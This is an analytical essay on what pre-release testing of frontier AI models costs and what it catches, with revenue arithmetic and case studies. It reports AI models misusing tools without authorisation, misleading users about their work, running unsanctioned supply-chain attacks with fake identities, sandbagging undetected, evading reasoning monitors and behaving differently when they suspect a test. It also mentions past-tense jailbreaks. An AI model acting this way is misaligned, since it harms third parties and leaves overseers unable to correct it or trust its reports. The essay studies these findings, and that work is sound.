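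Developers can also point out that testing starts long before outsiders arrive. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments (2025) describes outside work as a complement to internal teams' own two-stage assessment, first of capabilities and then of safeguards. If a company has tested a model for months, a week may be enough for an outsider to repeat its most important results. That is a fair defence of short windows if outsiders are there to confirm results, but a poor one if they are there to look for what the company missed, because that requires new tests.

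### Whether longer windows would find more

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Their argument does not rest on a direct comparison, such as having the same team test the same model for one week and then for four.

It is plausible that more time helps testers find flaws. If they have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day, and the days are independent, they have a 27% chance of finding it in three days and an 88% chance in twenty. But extra days don't help if their access doesn't let them detect the flaw. Testers who can only ask the model questions may have almost no chance of finding a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase.

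METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests that better access helps. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. She also credited improvements in the science of testing, so this case doesn't show how much access alone helped, let alone how much testing time matters.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report gives some evidence that extra checks can bring diminishing returns. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success instead raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change altered METR's conclusion that the risk was low. METR said that, for infrastructure reasons, it could not test on exactly the same tasks alternative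 versions of the software that steers the model, but it thought a full comparison was unlikely to change its view.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the measurement nearly useless. The same estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. More days on the same tasks probably would not have produced a robust estimate, but more time to build tasks that are harder to cheat on might have.

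METR also worries that a future model could appear better behaved because it has learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Extending the testing window from one week to four would help little with this danger unless the developer also gave evaluators much more access. But the extra weeks could greatly help an evaluator like Apollo, which knows what experiments it needs but has no time to develop them.

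## What a delayed release costs

The delay caused by testing is the time between a model's actual release date and the date the developer would have released it without the tests. Nobody can observe that second date, so every figure for delay is partly a guess.

Suppose a developer spends four weeks testing a model and fixing what the tests find, while other staff spend five weeks setting prices, writing documentation and preparing computers for customers. The tests add nothing to the wait. If testing and repairs took seven weeks, the delay would be two weeks. In general the delay is

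max(0, *t* + *r* − *w*)

where *t* is the time for tests, *r* the time for repairs and *w* the time that other launch work takes alongside them. METR's access to GPT-5 began four weeks before the release, but that doesn't show that METR held the model up by even a day.

Delay is easier to see when a developer adds tests at the last minute. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the company's upcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes how chief executive Dario Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei said in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic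 held back the first Claude model for much longer, about six months, and that this hurt the company commercially.

### Four ways to lose time

A staged release costs less than a full delay of the same length because some customers get the model on time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, under informal pressure from the US government. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had approved access and that nobody has published how officials chose them. If those organisations would have accounted for 30% of sales in those two weeks (an invented figure), OpenAI lost the other 70%, or about ten days' worth of sales.

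Stopping a model after release takes away something customers already use. That same summer the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. Customers learned without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they relied on, and they had no published criteria for when service would resume. The shutdown can be attributed to testing only if test results led to the order. The comparison is still useful because a developer that skips tests may face a withdrawal later.

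A developer can also postpone training. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

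Some reports, including Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly said that the six weeks applied to a model's public release. The lines Johnson quotes from the essay describe a separate pause, with no stated length. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, "were not yet at the standard" it wanted. Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both distinguish between the two decisions.

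Only one of Anthropic's two decisions, the pause in releases, is clearly the kind of delay that testing causes. The company checked a safeguard, found it inadequate and postponed some launches. It is unclear whether the training delay will postpone a release by six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today, and some of the security work might save time later, but Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

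A developer can also withhold a finished model after testing it. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, over its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The loss grows until the developer releases the model or has a successor ready to sell.

### The price of 30 days

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the three months to September 30, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each day of delay forgoes $18.4 million in sales, and 30 days forgo about $553 million. The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model would add only 1%, a 30-day delay forgoes $55 million.

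Even so, delay is likely to cost a large developer far more than the tests. Under the 10% assumption, one day of delay costs more than the US testing centre's annual budget of $10 million, and 30 days cost about seven times the annual budget of its British counterpart. A developer that wants to save money should therefore focus more on starting tests early enough to run alongside other work than on the price of the tests.

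Lost sales overstate the lost profit, since a company that sells less also uses less computing to serve customers. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same period of 2025. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of the $33.24 billion in revenue. If these expenses fell in proportion to revenue, the lost profit from a 30-day delay would be about $240 million. A delay would probably save much less than that assumes, because some of the money goes on training and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which it must pay for whether or not a model is late.

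The 10% figure is hard to check. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second quarter and the third, and its prospectus puts net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. New models presumably contributed, but so did new products and extra computing capacity, and no one outside the company can separate their effects. Past growth may also be a poor guide to the future. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its growth rate "may not be sustainable". *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes another warning to investors, that using AI in the company's own research may advance its models "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

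Suspending a model after release can cost more per day than launching it late, because the company loses existing revenue as well as the expected increase. For every tenth of Anthropic's revenue that depended on the models, a nineteen-day shutdown would cost between $240 million, at the second quarter's daily revenue, and $350 million, at the third's. If half of revenue depended on them, the shutdown would cost the equivalent of nine and a half days' total sales. A 30-day delay that forgoes 10% of revenue would cost three days' sales, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a shutdown by about 32 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a month of testing, but the calculation leaves out customers who switch suppliers permanently.

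We can learn little about the cost from how investors reacted to the November announcement. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day. Under the 10% assumption, Anthropic would forgo about $774 million over a six-week delay, or roughly 0.06% of the $1.3 trillion market value reported by Scripps News. A loss that small would not be visible in one day's trading, so something else moved the price.

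### How much more a late model must sell

People who think testing repays its cost sometimes argue that buyers will take up a well-tested model faster. The extra sales that this requires are easy to work out. Suppose a model sells at a steady rate of *s* a day for *T* days, until a successor replaces it. Without delay it brings in *sT*. If testing delays it by *d* days and the successor still arrives on schedule, only *T* − *d* selling days remain. To bring in the same total, the daily rate must rise by

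*T*/(*T* − *d*) − 1 = *d*/(*T* − *d*)

| Selling life without delay | 14 days lost | 30 days lost | 42 days lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 days | 40% | 158% | 600% |
| 180 days | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| 365 days | 4% | 9% | 13% |

The 49-day row is an extreme case. It comes from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, where the best model has kept the top place for a median of 49 days. Many customers keep paying for a model after another one beats it, because they have built software around it or because it is cheaper, so its selling life is probably much longer than 49 days. But sales may be strongest in the first weeks, in which case a delay that takes away a model's time at the top would hurt more than the formula implies.

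The formula also assumes that the successor arrives on time. If the successor is *e* days late, the model sells for *e* more days, and the required rise falls to (*d* − *e*)/(*T* − *d* + *e*). With a 180-day life, a 30-day delay and a successor 20 days late, the required rise is 10/170, or about 6%. If the successor is 30 days late, the model sells for its full 180 days and no rise is required.

The company as a whole still loses something, because every later model also reaches the market a month late. The loss is small in a market that isn't growing, but larger when revenue rises by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did. If all of that growth depended on release dates, which is surely too strong an assumption, a permanent one-month lag would keep revenue about 12% lower than it would otherwise be for as long as growth continued at that pace.

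### What users, rivals and China have to do with it

A delayed release hurts others besides the developer. Customers usually buy a better model because it is worth more to them than its price, so the developer's lost sales understate the total loss. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the postponed training does not affect the availability of current models. Users therefore keep their current service but go without the improvement. That may matter little to someone drafting emails. But if the new model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment a month earlier, patients would bear most of the loss, which would not appear in any company's accounts.

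A delay also gives rivals time to release their own models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

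Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because, he says, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a lead over an American rival and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. If American developers lost six weeks on each of four generations while Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be almost gone.

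A delay of a given length may also lose more progress than it used to. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. On that estimate, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did then. The estimate also supports waiting, because it implies that each month of development now gives testers about twice as much new capability to examine.

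The US government has so far favored speed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei accepts part of the competitive argument and opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to restrain China. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the lead is and how much of it a delay would use up, and neither side has good measurements of these.

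Even without China, a cautious developer would still pay the full cost of its own delay, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $553 million and prevents an expected $2 billion of harm. If the developer would have borne only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, waiting saves it $200 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would release the model, although a delay would leave everyone together about $1.4 billion better off, before counting what users lose by waiting. Legal liability helps by making the developer bear more of the harm, but in this example it would have to bear about 28% before waiting made financial sense. Amodei wants to keep liability but doubts that it is enough, and thezvi agrees.

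Amodei says that Anthropic has at times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and he hopes others will follow its example. Some evidence suggests that this can work. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. But admitting evaluators is probably much cheaper than delaying a release by six weeks, so rivals' willingness to do the first doesn't show that they would do the second.

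### Whether a common rule would solve the problem

If every frontier developer had to wait, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor. Rivals' models and successors would be late too, so in the formula *e* would be close to *d* and the relative loss would shrink towards zero. Users would still lose a month's use of better models, and a national rule would not bind foreign developers.

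Amodei also tries to address foreign competition in his proposal. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his plan for an agency that would set capability thresholds for all frontier developers and could block the training or deployment of a model above a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei would pair this with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because one company that ignores it could endanger the public. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, so even Anthropic hasn't promised to continue them alone.

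Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks a common rule would create a new danger. Quoted in Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape them and keep newcomers out. Limiting the rule to frontier developers, as Amodei suggests, would spare small companies until they built a frontier model. Whether the rule protected the public or the incumbents would depend heavily on who set the thresholds and whether outsiders could challenge them.

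De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review models before release, but she worries that nobody knows how long a review will last. A US executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access for up to thirty days before release, but she says it is unclear when that period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why.

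A known time limit makes review less disruptive for developers, even if the average review is just as long. A developer that knows a review will take 30 days can submit the model 30 days before its planned launch and stay on schedule, provided the model is ready for testing by then. If the review might take anywhere from 10 to 50 days, the developer has to submit much earlier or risk missing the date. But under automatic release, an understaffed agency could run out of time on the model that most needs a longer review. De Mooy's plan allows a limited extension when officials need more evidence, which would help if the agency noticed the problem in time.

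### Time to repair, and weights that nobody can recall

When a model is good at finding software flaws, delaying its release can help defenders find and repair them first, provided they can use the model before attackers get anything similar. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says other companies are uncovering flaws on a similar scale.

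Defenders gain from a delay only if they can use the model, or at least its findings, while the public waits. Staged release, which gives selected partners early access, therefore suits this purpose better than a complete delay. But De Mooy warns that researchers, small firms and civil society groups may never get onto the approved list. A short head start also limits how much defenders can repair. If an organisation had 18,000 flaws and could repair 500 a week, it would need 36 weeks to repair them all, and a two-week head start would cover 1,000. That could still help considerably if it repaired the most dangerous flaws first.

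Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that defenders may not stay ahead, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them. He cites early expert polling that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

The case for waiting is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't recall them. Zhang adds that the developer also can't monitor how they are used, and that anyone with the skill can remove the filters or train away the model's refusals.

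Delaying a release for testing is worth more when the model can't be withdrawn afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra month of tests has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $10 billion of harm. If the model is downloadable and nobody can recall it, the tests prevent an expected $200 million of harm. If the developer could notice the flaw after release and stop 90% of the harm by withdrawing the model, the tests prevent only an expected $20 million.

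Delaying a release is less valuable if similar weights are already public. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge of biology that could be misused. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. If OpenAI had held gpt-oss back for another month, anyone willing to download a Chinese model could still have had similar performance on this test. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add some new biological capabilities. A developer deciding whether to wait therefore has to compare its model with all those that people can already download, and repeat the comparison as new weights come out.

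## Dangers that testing found before release

The main benefit to weigh against these costs is catching dangers. A danger counts as caught if someone found it before release and the developer did not already know about it. A repeat test, an independent test or later evidence must also have confirmed it, and the developer must then have done something different, such as holding the model back, limiting who could use it or changing its safeguards.

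Whether a test result changed a developer's decision is the hardest part to check, because outsiders rarely know what the developer had planned. A company that adds a filter after a bad result might have added it anyway. The best evidence is usually the developer's own statement that a result led to a change, which is more believable when the change had a downside for the company.

A list of catches isn't enough to estimate *p*, the chance that tests find a serious danger, because nobody knows how many dangers there were to find. Four catches would be an excellent record if there were five dangers and a poor one if there were fifty. But even one catch shows that *p* and *q*, the chance that the developer acts on the finding, are both above zero.

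### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to a limited group of defensive partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, which the security company Airbus Protect (2026) describes on its blog. Anthropic said the model was too powerful for general release, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

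UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

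Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But even a 7% rate could be enough for an attacker who can retry.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access to them. The model failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the equipment.

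Mythos Preview counts as a case where testing found a danger before release. UK AISI gives no date for its tests, so Anthropic's staff probably discovered the danger and UK AISI confirmed it.

How much harm the restriction prevented is less clear, because OpenAI released a similar model, GPT-5.5, the same month. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on UK AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic's aim was to keep the capability rare, the restriction achieved that for only a few weeks, although OpenAI's safeguards kept ordinary users from getting everything UK AISI had measured.

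Anthropic's model also kept improving. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the 32-step attack could easily be luck. The first successes on the industrial range are harder to attribute to luck, so the April tests understated the abilities of the model Anthropic's partners might soon be using.

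### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached it.

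Astra might have seen the flaws in the Chrome test during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI says that in assessments led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

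The security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had not identified. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. These results support OpenAI's claim of a large jump better than they support the phrase "many well-protected systems".

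Stronger confirmation came three months after release. UK AISI built a range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberate way in, and told the models only what to take control of. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Astra's results imply a true success rate above about 76%, with 95% confidence. The median successful run cost $429 with Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

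The result comes close to meeting the second definition of Critical, with some reservations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was small, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than the institute intended.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It trained the model to refuse more requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber prompts, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited who could use the advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work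 unrelated to cybersecurity.

Testing deserves only part of the credit for this. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that incident also shaped Astra's safeguards. OpenAI also knew that each new model would probably be better at hacking than the last. Astra still counts as a catch because OpenAI learned from the tests that the model had crossed the threshold at which its policy requires more protection.

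### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, but in tests it sometimes went too far. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) cites Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions. In one task it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had and had not done, which makes it harder for them to correct the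 model when it oversteps.

This case shows the clearest change of decision, because OpenAI planned a launch and then did not go ahead with it. The evidence that the fault was real is much weaker, since Jain's account gives no failure rates and no outside tester has published results for the model. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a fault that kept it from releasing a product, so the testing probably found a real one.

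OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is not clear whether OpenAI trained the new model from GPT-6.1, though Origo reports that the company could use the withheld model as a base for later ones. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That looks like a milder form of one of the problems that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1.

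The same system card also reports that, in testing, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version had become easier to trick into giving harmful help. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Testing may most often catch problems like this, which need only small repairs and seldom make the news.

### What government testers found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US government's testing centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates websites and other software for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

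These flaws were serious and quickly repaired, but they don't count as dangers found before release. The American testers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers were exposed until the repair.

From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI changed its software, filters and enforcement in response. ChatGPT agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August, so some of the reports probably arrived before release. AISI describes its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary and ongoing. Ongoing testing suits safeguards because developers can keep repairing them after launch.

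### A finding that changed no visible decision

Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. The institute gave it difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not reach any real system. The testers also switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks.

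OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

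OpenAI's own tests of whether a model oversteps its limits had given the opposite result, with Astra doing better than Sol on each one.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked a planted target outside its hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a command that a monitor had blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
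| Completed a supply-chain attack on an outside target | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The institute had therefore found something important that OpenAI's tests missed. How Astra would behave outside a simulation is uncertain. It often considered, sometimes correctly, that its surroundings might be fake, and it may attack only when it thinks nothing is real. It also often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. That reply could count as a kind of permission, but Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

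AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared on September 28, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI had already disclosed the problem at launch. Its system card reported such behaviour in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The gap between 12% and 29.2% may come from different scenarios or ways of counting, so it is not evidence that Astra got worse.

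OpenAI released Astra with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, a sensible response to a model that oversteps. But OpenAI attributes that monitoring to its experience of using Astra internally, and it did not mention the British result when it announced the system two days before launch. The finding may have influenced discussions inside the company. On the public evidence, though, it changed no decision, so it does not count as a catch, even though it was confirmed and important.

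The finding could still have been useful. A business that read the card would have learned to spell out what an agent may touch, which cut the rate from 12% to 0.4% in these simulations. A release can also be defensible after a bad finding if the safeguards already planned are good enough, and UK AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But if OpenAI would have deployed those safeguards anyway, any harm they prevented was not prevented by the finding.

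OpenAI also released Astra despite finding that the model's written reasoning, which the company monitors for misconduct, revealed less than earlier models' reasoning had. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. The company said it was confident enough to proceed because Astra was more likely than earlier models to respect restrictions. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

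### How much outsiders added

In these cases, outside testers found three things that OpenAI had missed:

- the two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which the American testers found after release
- ways around the safeguards against biological misuse, which UK AISI found partly before release
- Astra's supply-chain attacks, which UK AISI found before release, with no visible change of decision

Only tests of the biological safeguards clearly led to repairs that could have been made before release. The developers themselves made the discoveries that led to Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra being held back and to limits on Astra.

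A developer has more time and computing power than outside testers, so it will usually be the first to notice that its model has become much better at hacking. Outsiders are more likely to add something when they test a kind of attack that the developer hadn't considered. UK AISI modelled its supply-chain scenarios on recent incidents, including some that involved other companies' models.

In three days of testing, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned, its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo judged that with so little time, the result was not substantial evidence either way.

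The count of three is probably too low. Confidentiality agreements cover much of this work, and a developer that quietly fixes a problem has no duty to say who found it.

### False alarms

Testers can also raise false alarms. Anthropic's staff did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an extra week of biological tests eased their concern. A false alarm may lead a developer to spend time and money unnecessarily or to release a model that refuses legitimate requests.

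Some apparent false alarms come from deliberate caution. In July 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of the High level. It applied the High safeguards anyway because it could not rule the danger out. Under this precautionary classification, safeguards apply unless there is enough evidence that a model is safe.

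If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and safeguards would prevent $1 billion of harm in that case, the safeguards are worth $50 million on average. A developer should therefore apply them if they cost less. In 95% of such cases the model will turn out to be harmless, so a developer that never raises a false alarm is probably being too careless.

The best check on the 2025 warnings about biological risk is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to use either mid-2025 AI models or ordinary internet resources for laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The groups were about equal in size, so the difference was roughly one person, with about four completing the sequence in the AI group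 and five in the internet group.

The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The comparison of whole sequences was even less able to detect moderate effects. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about a quarter of the time.

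The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models could not carry most novices through difficult laboratory work, and to that extent the alarm over ChatGPT agent looks somewhat overcautious in hindsight. But the trial doesn't show that the help was negligible, and it included no trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice. It is also a poor guide to current models. Astra's average score on hard virology questions is more than twice that of human virologists, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

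Precaution has looked more justified in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said, based on preliminary results, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's later tests, and tests by Irregular and UK AISI, supported that concern.

### Danger claims as marketing

A more cynical reading is that developers like to call their models dangerous. Calling a model "too powerful to release" is a boast as well as a warning, and it may impress investors and corporate buyers. If the developer also runs the tests and writes the report, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the danger is exaggerated.

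Independent results offer a way to check a developer's claims. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that UK AISI had to judge only whether Mythos Preview was a real step up, not what Anthropic's motives were, and that it could compare the model with earlier ones because it had run the same kinds of tests since 2023. AISI found that the model was a step up. Whether the model could take over the simulated network does not depend on Anthropic's motives, though the company may well have enjoyed the attention.

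The same tests also weakened part of the claim. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on them within weeks, so any impression that Anthropic alone had such a model did not last. An independent tester is useful here because it has no stake in whether the claim holds up.

A company that reports exceptional hacking ability in its model is also advertising how capable the model is. It gains much less, and loses sales, when it admits that a model exceeds its permissions and misleads its users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Such admissions are therefore more credible than reports of dangerous capabilities, which may partly be marketing.

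What companies leave out of their announcements fits the cynical reading better. The security firm Socket complains, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra advertised how rarely the model overstepped. OpenAI said there that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had, but it left out UK AISI's contrary finding, which appeared only in the much longer system card. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject too, but anyone can check the omission by comparing the two documents.

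## Why a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous

A miss is a danger that was present in a model at release but that testing did not find. Misses lower *p*, the chance that testing finds a serious danger. Nobody can count them reliably, because people learn of them only when something goes wrong or someone later finds the flaw.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Test scores often overstate how useful a model will be, because real work is messier than test questions. They can also hide dangers. Bengio and colleagues think reliable testing became harder during 2025, as models more often told tests apart from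 real use and exploited loopholes in the tests.

### Situations that the tests leave out

A model can handle every request in a test safely and still fail on one that nobody thought to include. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past models' trained refusals by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A tester who tried a thousand harmful prompts, all in the present tense, would have missed this.

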